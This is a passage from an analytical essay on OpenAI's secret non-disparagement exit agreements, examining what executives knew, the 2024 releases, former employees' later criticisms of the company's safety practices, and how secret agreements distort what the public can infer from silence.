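The remaining gap was OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the departing person. There is a fair reason to treat these differently, since each side had received a promise and a former executive might have wanted OpenAI to stay quiet about them. But the company could have let these people choose to end the agreement, and its public statement did not offer that.

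Hilton's strong guess was that the exception applied only to the group who had left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Piper wrote that it included Sutskever and likely Anthropic's leaders. If Hilton and Piper were right, the very few people OpenAI still barred from criticizing it had helped to run the company, so their views on whether it was being careful would have been unusually well informed. Sutskever's public confidence in OpenAI is also hard to interpret if he was not free to express doubts.

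### Free to criticise, but perhaps not to say so

When the 2017 employee received their message, they wanted to acknowledge it publicly. But they noticed that OpenAI had released them from the promise not to criticise it, but not from the promise to keep quiet about the agreement. They didn't think they could say "OpenAI released me from my non-disparagement agreement", because that would reveal that there had been one.

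They wrote back to human resources for permission to disclose the old agreement, and got it. They acknowledged that they might have been "unusually cautious or pedantic". Another commenter pointed out that people who got the broader message about not enforcing "the Agreement" could presumably ignore the secrecy clause too. But a cautious person would have had to infer this from one sentence in an email, and many of these people had just spent years under a contract with unlimited liability.

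As a result, outsiders could learn little from a former employee's silence even after the release.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to get around this by asking every former OpenAI employee who was free of the agreement to say so. As more people did, the silence of the rest would become more informative. The idea came from warrant canaries. When the US government secretly orders a company to hand over customers' data, the company usually cannot tell anyone, so some companies posted a notice that they had never received such an order. If one arrived, they could take the notice down without breaking the rules, and attentive readers would understand.

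They made this request alongside their list of former staff. Around the start of June, only five of the more than 500 possible signers had publicly said that OpenAI had released them.

The writers were most worried about people in policy and testing jobs, including Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. They didn't know whether either had signed. Several people on the original list wrote in to say they had never signed, and the writers removed their names.

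Hilton doubted that the agreements had much effect on people in such jobs, who usually avoid attacking particular companies anyway so as not to seem partisan. Another commenter replied that this made the exceptions more important, because if a normally neutral official comes to think that a company is dangerous, the public needs to know whether that official has a private reason to keep quiet. Both points seem right. Nobody showed that an agreement had changed any official's judgement, but nobody outside could have checked while the agreements were secret.

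Piper addressed the worry about numbers in the same comments, saying she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". All of the half a dozen or so former employees who had talked to her before the release later told her that OpenAI had released them from the contract, and she could see no reason why the company would have favoured them. Many others had since told her the same, and nobody had contacted her to say they were still waiting. She also thought it would have been a foolish risk for OpenAI to secretly keep some people bound when it was already facing a lot of criticism.

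Piper's first six cases make a narrow release very unlikely, but they leave room for a modest number of exceptions. If OpenAI had released only half of the people who signed, the chance that six people picked at random had all been released would be 1 in 64, or less than 2%. If it had released nine in ten, the chance would be about 53%. The list's writers replied that their concern was a few important exceptions, even if OpenAI had released most people.

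The one gap Piper knew of was that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive a message. Everyone she knew of who then wrote to human resources got a release, but someone who had left in 2018 and didn't follow the news might not have known to ask.

Hilton suggested some ordinary reasons why so few people had spoken up. Some still feared retaliation or were unsure of their legal position, and some were taking their time deciding what to say. He thought most did not want to attach their names to a controversy or had no wish to disparage OpenAI. The figure of five probably reflects this reluctance much more than the number of people OpenAI released.

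### Control over who could sell

The release did not affect employees' confidentiality agreements, which Barnes thought did more than the non-disparagement clause to discourage criticism.

It also left OpenAI in charge of tender offers, so the company could still bar critics from selling. In her second Vox report, Piper therefore asked OpenAI to commit to never excluding people from sales for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

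In late May a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude current or former employees from tender offers "under any circumstances", and if so, which ones. He also asked when it might force people to sell their units back. He had not received an answer when CNBC reported on his emails on 11 June. OpenAI told CNBC that it was responding to individual inquiries.

About a week later, OpenAI changed its rules in a document shared through the software employees use to manage their equity. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and that people who had left for competitors would take part in the ordinary tender offers on the same terms as other former employees. The company also said it would not enforce any provision that forced people to sell their units back at fair market value,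 and would revise its documents accordingly.

If OpenAI now gave everyone the $10 million limit that had applied to current staff, a former employee with $6 million in vested units could sell them all in one tender offer instead of three.

Current employees kept one advantage. If people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, OpenAI would let current staff sell first. For example, if investors agreed to buy $500 million of units, current employees wanted to sell $400 million and former employees wanted to sell $200 million, former employees could sell only $100 million. They could sell about $167 million if OpenAI reduced everyone's sales in proportion. This put people who left at a disadvantage, but it applied to all former employees alike, so OpenAI could not use it to punish a particular critic.

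The new document did not mention donation rounds.

OpenAI seems to have followed through on the main changes. Fortune (2024) reported in December that OpenAI had loosened the rules for a new tender offer, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two colleagues might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

Under the new rules, as CNBC described them, OpenAI promised equal limits to the people who took part in its sales. But the rules did not include the commitment Piper had asked for, that OpenAI would never exclude someone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

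## What OpenAI's leaders knew

In his apology, Altman said he had not known that "this" was happening. It isn't obvious what he meant, because a chief executive could know about some parts of OpenAI's exit process and not others:

- OpenAI could cancel the vested units of anyone who left without signing a release.
- Its exit letters told people so.
- The release contained a lifelong ban on criticism.
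- Staff were giving people a week to sign, and had threatened to shut at least one person out of tender offers.

Altman had just mentioned the provision on cancelling equity, so he probably meant that he had not known about that power or the letters that used it. He did not say he was unaware of the ban on criticism.

Altman may well have known about the non-disparagement agreements. If Hilton and Piper were right about who had mutual agreements, OpenAI and Sutskever had promised not to disparage each other, and OpenAI probably had the same arrangement with the founders of Anthropic. It would be strange if Altman didn't know about such a deal with his own co-founder. But he could have known that senior people signed these agreements without knowing that OpenAI was threatening researchers' equity to get them signed.

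### Who signed what

The case that Altman knew about the equity provisions rests mainly on his signature on the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023, the contract that governed employees' units. Piper read the agreement to check whether OpenAI had the powers it claimed, and found three signatures at the end, all Altman's. Quartz later wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know".

Altman's signature is weak evidence that he studied the agreement's terms, because he would have signed it whether he had studied every clause or none. But it does make it hard to argue that his subordinates created the power to cancel units without ever presenting it to him.

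The document was also an "amended and restated" agreement, meaning it replaced an earlier version. Someone signing a new version of a long contract might ask the lawyers only what had changed, and so might not hear about an old clause. But Altman knew OpenAI's corporate structure well. The New Yorker credits him with devising the capped-profit company, according to extracts quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the blogger thezvi. He had good reason to care how its equity worked, though perhaps less reason to think about people who had left.

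Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed an exit letter that Vox published. The threat is much harder to overlook in that letter than in a long company agreement, because it is a plain sentence addressed to one person. Companies often add an executive's signature to standard letters automatically, so Kwon may not have looked at each one, but someone had to approve the wording. Yoon ran the department that sent out the papers and dealt with people who objected, so she was better placed than Altman to know what was going on. She had left OpenAI by the time Vox named her.

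Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the general release, which contained both the vested equity terms and the ban on criticism. OpenAI was still using it on 29 April 2024. But the Aestas agreement and the exit letter called for a release of claims, so Altman and Kwon could have read their own documents closely without learning that the release would also restrict what people could say.

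Some news outlets did not make this distinction. Gizmodo, for example, listed Altman, Kwon and Yoon together as people who had reportedly signed clawback provisions. All three did, but a clause in a company agreement and a letter to a departing employee are different kinds of evidence about what the signer knew.

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the equity documents without Altman's knowledge, and whether his signature contradicted his public statements. OpenAI did not directly answer the first question and did not respond to the second. Kwon instead sent a statement apologising for "the distress this has caused" and saying the company had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible. The statement gave no details to support Altman's denial. If Altman had simply signed what the lawyers gave him, OpenAI could have said so, though it may have kept quiet on legal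 advice because former employees might still have sued.

### When the company noticed

Kwon gave staff a fuller account in an internal message that leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019 and wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for how long it had taken to catch.

He sent the message between Altman's apology on 18 May and Vox's second report on 22 May, which would mean the threat was caught around 20 April. Human resources staff had already been making the threat, so they can't have discovered it then. Presumably somebody with more authority, or a lawyer, realised in April that the term was a problem.

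Some accounts put the discovery in February 2024 instead. Both dates could be right if someone spotted the term in February but did not get the attention of Kwon's team until April, or if Kwon counted from when the company started rewriting its papers. His date is also close to Kokotajlo's departure in April and not long after Aschenbrenner's refusal, so executives may have looked at the exit papers because people had begun refusing to sign them. This is a guess, but it would explain why the term attracted notice only after five years.

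OpenAI was still using the old release on 29 April, so it matters when the team noticed the problem. If it noticed around 20 April, the delay of about nine days might just reflect slow paperwork. If it noticed in February, it had known for 60 to 88 days. Altman said only that his team had been fixing the documents for about a month. He did not say when he had found out himself.

### Markov's declaration

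In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved to Anthropic, added a sworn declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that in it he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he knew about the non-disparagement agreements and how involved he was in them.

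Markov described a company-wide meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause. According to Futurism, Vox published the documents with Altman's signature immediately after the meeting. Markov concluded that Altman was "very likely lying to employees about a number of other important topics", including OpenAI's commitment to building AGI safely.

The declaration is useful evidence that Altman made his denial in person to his own staff, many of whom stood to receive the same exit papers one day, as well as in a post on X. It is weaker evidence of what he knew. In The Decoder's account, too, Markov's conclusion that Altman had lied is an inference from the signatures on the leaked documents, which everyone else had also seen. A witness who had discussed the agreements with Altman before May 2024 could have said much more about what he knew.

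Whether the Aestas agreement contradicts Altman depends on what he denied at the meeting. He had signed the agreement, which allowed OpenAI to cancel vested units, so it contradicts him if he said he had never heard of that power. The agreement doesn't mention criticism, so it doesn't show that he was lying if he said he hadn't known that people were losing their right to criticise the company.

Markov's job at a competitor is some reason to treat his account with caution, though he may have gone there partly because he had stopped trusting Altman. The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief, finding that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues she had to decide at that stage. OpenAI's lawyers therefore didn't have to answer Markov's account in detail.

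### Altman's record of candour

Later evidence mostly concerns whether Altman is honest in general. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on sources inside OpenAI to recount his firing and return. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker profile of him, published in April 2026, describes memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei that amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Farrow and Marantz found no single conclusive piece of evidence in either man's papers. Many of the incidents, such as offering the same job to two people, might seem minor individually.

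One of their stories closely resembles the matter of the exit papers. While OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now contained a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually got another colleague to confirm it to Altman. Altman told the New Yorker that he did not remember this.

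If Amodei's account is accurate, Altman had previously denied that an OpenAI contract contained an important term. He might have been lying, which would make his 2024 denial look worse. Or he might not have read the final text, which would make it more believable that he signed the Aestas agreement without knowing what was in it. The story fits both explanations, so people can take it as confirming whichever one they already assume.

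People who had worked closely with Altman testified about his honesty at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that he had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati also said that he told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired him, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice reported (2026).

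Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, and Altman disagreed with their assessments. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

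The trial does not seem to have examined the exit agreements. The Mendocino Voice and Bloomberg covered Altman's cross-examination at length, and neither reported any questions about the agreements. Musk's case was about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, so the treatment of departing staff was a side issue at most.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. Because the verdict was based on the time limit for suing, it also leaves open whether Altman was honest and which witnesses the jurors believed. Musk said he would appeal.

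Murati's and McCauley's evidence should make people less willing to take Altman's word for what he knew. But it concerns a pattern of behaviour, and someone who sometimes misleads his colleagues can still be telling the truth when he says he didn't read a contract.

### Did they know, avoid finding out, or sign without reading?

If OpenAI's leaders knew about the threat and approved of it, senior people would probably have been involved when an employee resisted. Something like this may have happened with the man who consulted a lawyer and received new papers, in which OpenAI threatened his access to tender offers instead of his units. Whoever made that change knew that the first threat had met resistance and had thought about how to replace it. This is the best evidence that somebody at OpenAI deliberately used the equity as leverage. But Vox could not establish who authorised the new threat,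 and it could have been Altman or a lawyer he had never met.

Another possibility is that the leaders suspected something unpleasant and preferred not to ask. If so, there would probably be warnings that nobody acted on and a preference for keeping things out of writing. Human resources staff did often suggest phone calls when employees objected by email, although many companies do that. Altman could also have noticed that almost nobody who left OpenAI criticised it in public, and wondered why.

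It's hard to say how likely he was to hear a complaint. Suppose 200 people with units left between 2019 and early 2024, and each departure had an independent 1 in 50 chance of leading to a complaint about the threat reaching him. The chance that he heard nothing would be 0.98^200, or just under 2%. If each departure had only a 1 in 200 chance, it would be about 37%. The secrecy clause makes 1 in 200 more plausible than it would be at most companies. The clause would have kept complaints from an honest leader as well as from one who preferred not to know.

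The most innocent explanation is that Altman and the others signed what their lawyers gave them. Some of the paperwork was careless, which fits this explanation. In the release, OpenAI mentioned non-competition obligations that the contract did not contain, which suggests that nobody had read it very carefully. If the explanation is right, the leaders should also have corrected the problem quickly once they knew about it. OpenAI abandoned the threat to people's equity within a day of Vox's first report and released most people from the ban on criticism within a week, but a company that had known all along would probably have done the same under that much pressure. OpenAI did much less between noticing the problem and Vox's first report, and that period is a better test of the explanation.

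Piper found it hard to understand how the executives could have signed both the equity documents and the exit letters without realising what was happening. That doubt seems justified for the executives as a group. Kwon and Yoon had signed a letter containing the explicit threat, and Lightcap's contract contained the whole exchange, so it is unlikely that none of them knew. The case against Altman personally is weaker. He may have lied, but it seems about as likely that he missed or forgot a clause in 2023 and never took much interest in how OpenAI treated departing employees.

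Deciding between these possibilities would be easier with the lawyers' covering notes to the April 2023 agreement, the instructions to human resources and the emails approving the threat about tender offers. If they showed that a lawyer had summarised the cancellation clause for Altman before he signed, for example, what he told his staff would be very hard to defend.

Lying would be the most serious wrong, because Altman would have allowed the company to threaten people with the loss of their savings and then deceived them while apologising. Deliberately avoiding the facts would be only a little better. American criminal law often treats someone who strongly suspects a fact, and takes steps to avoid confirming it, as if they had known it. The moral argument is similar, since such a person benefits from the policy and also has an excuse for it.

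Signing a contract without reading it is careless, and Altman conceded at least that much when he said he should have known. Chief executives can't read every contract they sign, and they pay lawyers partly for that reason, but this one governed most of many employees' pay. Altman could have asked what happened to departing employees' units without reading the whole contract.

Ignorance doesn't excuse the weeks after Kwon's team noticed. Even if the team noticed only on 20 April, it had nearly four weeks before Vox published anything. A two-line email could have told people with unsigned papers that their units were safe, and spared Kokotajlo those weeks of believing that he had lost most of what his family owned.

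## What former employees said once released

By the end of May 2024, OpenAI had told most of its former employees that they were free to criticise it. If the exit agreements had kept them from revealing anything that would undermine the company's case for building AGI first, they could now talk about it. Some did over the next two years, but much of the most useful information came from people who had never signed an agreement or who would not give their names.

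### The "right to warn"

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI sent its release messages, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

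The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and have no obligation to share any of it with civil society. Until governments oversee these companies effectively, they wrote, insiders are "among the few people" able to make them answer to the public. They asked the companies to promise four things:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with people's vested equity.
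- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had just promised its staff much of the first item. The last one was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets at their own discretion, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues included her in launch discussions even though they knew she might delay a launch. But she was describing objections made inside the company, and Achiam's worry was that colleagues might publish what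 they had heard. The signers had tried to address that worry by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and already had an anonymous hotline.

The signers gave their opinion and reported no new facts about OpenAI. Their argument is mostly relevant to OpenAI's promise to keep the race from becoming reckless, because they explained why outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping that promise. As an example, Hilton wrote when the letter came out that OpenAI had a well-written framework for testing its models for dangerous abilities, but that if the company gave the testers too little time, they might have nobody to complain to except the company.

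### How careful the company was

The next month, a company representative admitted something very similar, that OpenAI had squeezed the safety review of GPT-4o, the talking version of ChatGPT it presented on 13 May, into a single week. The representative told the Washington Post that this was "just not the best way to do it", as The Verge reported. Held said the company "didn't cut corners". The representative also said that the team responsible for the tests had the full support of top executives, according to the Post's article as republished by the Sun Journal. A week might be enough for a small update to a familiar model, so the timetable doesn't prove the tests were bad. Still, the admission was new information about how careful OpenAI was, and it is hard to dismiss as a grudge because it came from the company.

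Kokotajlo had made a broader accusation in June, when he told the New York Times that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing to be the first there". In his resignation email he had written that they were "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". He also said that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but changed little.

If Kokotajlo was right, OpenAI could hardly claim to be the careful developer that its argument for racing requires. But "recklessly" is an opinion, and Kokotajlo was unusually pessimistic, putting the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. Someone who believes that would probably call almost any race reckless, however well the companies ran their tests.

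Kokotajlo gave one specific example, which involved a joint OpenAI and Microsoft "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the tests without the board's approval. He said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the new Bing more widely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model.

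Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In April 2026 the New Yorker, in passages quoted by thezvi, reported that an employee had pulled McCauley, then a director, aside after a board meeting and told her about the "breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Hilton, who had once signed away his right to criticise OpenAI, said under his own name that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored".

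The evidence so far supports Kokotajlo's example more than Microsoft's denial of it. Microsoft deserves much of the blame, since OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. But the test raises a different problem for the argument for racing. OpenAI needed a very rich partner to keep up with Google, and if it could not make that partner wait for a safety review, its own caution was less effective.

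In September 2024, William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had left security vulnerabilities open for long periods (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders, 2024). He said these would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so.

Security matters a lot to the case for building AGI first. Suppose OpenAI is a year ahead of a less careful rival. If the rival steals its model, OpenAI loses its lead and has in effect paid for the rival's research. A company that races for the sake of safety therefore has to protect its models unusually well.

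Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint in June. He told Patel he had written a memo about weak security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him. The company's official reason was that he had leaked information.

Saunders also testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous abilities, but he did not describe particular cases. He credited the company with pioneering some of this testing and added that the incentives to move fast "apply to the entire industry".

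That last remark limits what his evidence can show. The race reasoning holds only if OpenAI is more careful than whoever would otherwise be first, and people who had worked only at OpenAI couldn't say much about the others. Neel Nanda could say more, because he had worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind. When he signed the open letter, he wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about at either company. This is slight evidence that they were doing better than OpenAI, though he still worked at one of them. OpenAI could have had all the faults Saunders described and still have been the most careful company in the race, but that would not be very reassuring.

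### Which promises it kept

OpenAI had promised its superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Saunders told the Senate that the team's leaders had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". According to thezvi's extracts from later reporting in The New Yorker, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The team's members believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

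The two percentages are shares of different totals. The promise covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company presumably bought more afterwards. If its total had tripled, the promised amount would have been about 6.7 percent of the new total. For 2 percent to have been the full promised amount, the total would have had to grow tenfold before the team broke up in May 2024. Murati, then the chief technology officer, also reportedly told Leike to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that the company wasn't keeping it.

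Leike told the New Yorker that OpenAI's promise of chips for its safety researchers had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, the promise helped keep them at the company while they waited for chips, most of which never came. Of everything that came out after former employees were released, this probably most weakens the argument for racing, which assumes that OpenAI will keep its safety promises.

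The twelve former employees who tried to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 were worried about a different promise. They argued that OpenAI's planned restructuring would "fundamentally violate its mission" if the non-profit gave up control of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who was also advising the group behind the open letter, filed their brief. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it.

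Apart from Markov's declaration about Altman's honesty, the brief was reportedly mainly an argument about what OpenAI's public commitments required, which anyone could have made from the published documents. Former employees could add what the company had told them when recruiting them, which matters if it used the non-profit's control to persuade people to join. Less than two weeks later, Fortune reported, Lessig, Hinton, Russell and others made a similar case in "Not For Private Gain", an open letter they sent to the non-profit's board.

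The former employees' warning did not fully come true, because the non-profit formally kept control in the October 2025 restructuring. But it now owns 26 percent of the company, and all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, according to the New Yorker, so most of the people who are supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission also help run it.

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the groups called it the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. It covers four areas: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, safety and transparency, and conflicts of interest.

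One of their main findings was that OpenAI planned to abolish its cap on investors' profits. Removing the cap would give investors more to gain if OpenAI won the race to build AGI, and it would break another of the company's promises about who would benefit from AGI.

The two groups drew on hundreds of sources, and the collection is useful to anyone looking for a pattern in OpenAI's broken promises. But because it is a compilation, it is weaker evidence that the exit agreements had been hiding something. Its publishers are also campaigners. Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls OpenAI "an unaccountable Big Tech giant", so each item is best judged by its source document.

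### How close the rivals were

Former employees revealed much less about the other parts of the argument. The best-known critics largely agreed with OpenAI that AGI was coming soon. Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance it would arrive by 2027, and Saunders thought someone could plausibly build it within three years.

They disagreed with the company about what should follow from this. Saunders wanted the law to require independent tests before and after a model's release. Kokotajlo wanted a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" to take charge instead of a few private companies racing each other in secret. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, called the race a risky gamble when he announced his departure in January 2025. These are opinions about whether anyone should be racing, and someone who never worked at OpenAI could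 hold them.

Some of the former employees' criticisms have since become respectable inside the company. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped how serious the stakes are, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki was not admitting that OpenAI had raced recklessly. But a former employee bound by a non-disparagement agreement might have had reason to consult a lawyer before writing the same sentence about OpenAI in early 2024.

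According to The New Yorker's investigation, Altman warned American intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said the government would have to give OpenAI billions of dollars to keep up. When they pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He told one official he would follow up with proof, but never did. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

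If the account is right, he cited a rival's project when asking for money but couldn't show that the project existed. The argument for racing depends on such claims, which listeners usually have to take on trust. In this case the listeners were intelligence officials, and OpenAI's exit agreements had never covered them.

In the other story, OpenAI's executives discussed raising money by getting world powers to bid against each other for its technology, an early idea that staff called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma", in which each country would pay because it feared what would happen if only the others did. The executives dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious about it.

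OpenAI had justified its existence by pointing to a race that was already under way, but if the plan was serious, its leaders were also willing to start a new race to raise money. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, so he has reason to remember the episode unfavorably, but the New Yorker also relied on several other people and on documents from the time. The employees who stopped the plan could do so only because they knew about it, which supports the open letter's claim about insiders.

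### Was there much to hide?

The technology newsletter Platformer was unimpressed by the open letter. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was about the tests in India, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's writer complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their worries to particular products and decisions, and have little to say about what safe development would look like. The writer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain some of the vagueness, and agreed that employees should be able to talk about the risks they see.

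The complaint about India looks weaker now that Microsoft has reportedly confirmed the test, but the general point is stronger. Five former OpenAI employees signed the open letter by name, and twelve signed the court brief. Even if nobody signed both, that is 17 people, about 3 percent of the 500 possible signers of the exit agreement counted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that most of the people OpenAI tried so hard to silence had nothing dramatic to say.

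The release also doesn't account for everything former employees said. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had refused to sign. Leike posted his criticism of OpenAI's safety culture six days before the company sent the release messages. Hilton clearly needed the release, and Saunders may have needed it too. As far as the public record shows, the non-disparagement clause had suppressed the opinions of some very well-informed people and perhaps a handful of facts.

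Barnes offered a better explanation of why so many others stayed quiet. She wrote that many people at AI companies, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly beyond a small, trusted circle. She listed confidentiality agreements first among the biggest reasons, since they already forbid any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company.

She ranked companies' informal power second. A company could become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, make life harder for their friends who still worked there, or lie to its staff about what the critic had done. Her last reason was that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. She did not count the non-disparagement clause among the biggest reasons.

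Barnes runs research at an organisation that needs AI companies to let it test their models, so she probably feels informal pressure more than someone who has left the field. But her account fits what happened with the superalignment team. In 2024 Saunders could tell the Senate that the team had struggled for resources. The figure of 1 to 2 percent is far more useful to an outsider but was probably confidential, and the New Yorker got it in 2026 from people it did not name. If the non-disparagement clause had been the main obstacle, someone would more likely have published that figure under their own name in the summer of 2024.

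There is also some evidence of informal pressure. All the OpenAI employees who signed the open letter while still at the company did so anonymously, although OpenAI had by then dropped the threat to vested equity. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

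Barnes liked an idea of Paul Christiano's that might get around some of this. A company would mark certain public promises as "underlined statements", and employees could anonymously add corrections, which the company would have to display next to them. She thought it would suit promises to stop development at a certain point until particular safeguards were in place. If OpenAI had underlined its promise of 20 percent, the public might have learned within months that the team was getting far less, without anyone having to resign or find a journalist.

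### What silence told the public

Before May 2024, former employees rarely criticised OpenAI, which seemed to count in its favour. An invented example shows how badly a secret agreement can mislead people who treat a lack of criticism as a good sign.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an AI company has a serious safety problem. Ten people leave, and none of them says anything. The outsider assumes that if there were a problem, each person would have a 20 percent chance of speaking up, independently of the others, and that if there were no problem, nobody would complain.

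With a problem, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. Without one, it is 1. Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, the chance of a problem given ten silences is:

0.107 / (0.107 + 1) ≈ 0.10

The outsider was unsure before and now thinks the chance of a problem is only about 10 percent, which is reasonable given what they know.

But suppose all ten have signed an agreement like OpenAI's, which has cut each person's chance of speaking from 20 percent to 1 percent. Ten silences are now very likely even if there is a problem, with a chance of 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The right answer is:

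0.904 / (0.904 + 1) ≈ 0.47

The outsider has learned almost nothing from the silence and should still put the probability close to 50 percent. But because the agreement is secret, they don't know that and keep putting it at 10 percent.

The assumption that people decide independently matters a lot. Former colleagues talk to each other, and many would wait to see whether someone else spoke first. In the extreme case, where all ten follow one person who has a 20 percent chance of speaking, their silence should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 44 percent, even if no agreement restricted them. Real groups fall between this extreme and full independence, so people probably read too much into the silence of OpenAI's former staff, even apart from the agreements.

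The other obstacles Barnes described also shrink the effect of the secret agreement. Suppose confidentiality agreements and informal pressure have already reduced each person's chance of speaking about a problem to 5 percent. If ten people independently stay silent, the estimated chance of a problem would be about 37 percent. If a secret non-disparagement agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 1 percent, the estimate should rise to 47 percent. On these numbers, the ordinary pressures explain most of why silence is weak evidence, as Barnes thought.

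Outsiders can allow for the ordinary pressures, because it is well known that technology companies have confidentiality agreements and that people worry about their careers. Their estimate would then be 37 percent, which is still ten points too low. They could correct the rest of the error only if they knew about the exit agreement, which the people who could have told them had promised not to disclose.

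## Whether the agreements were lawful, and which laws followed

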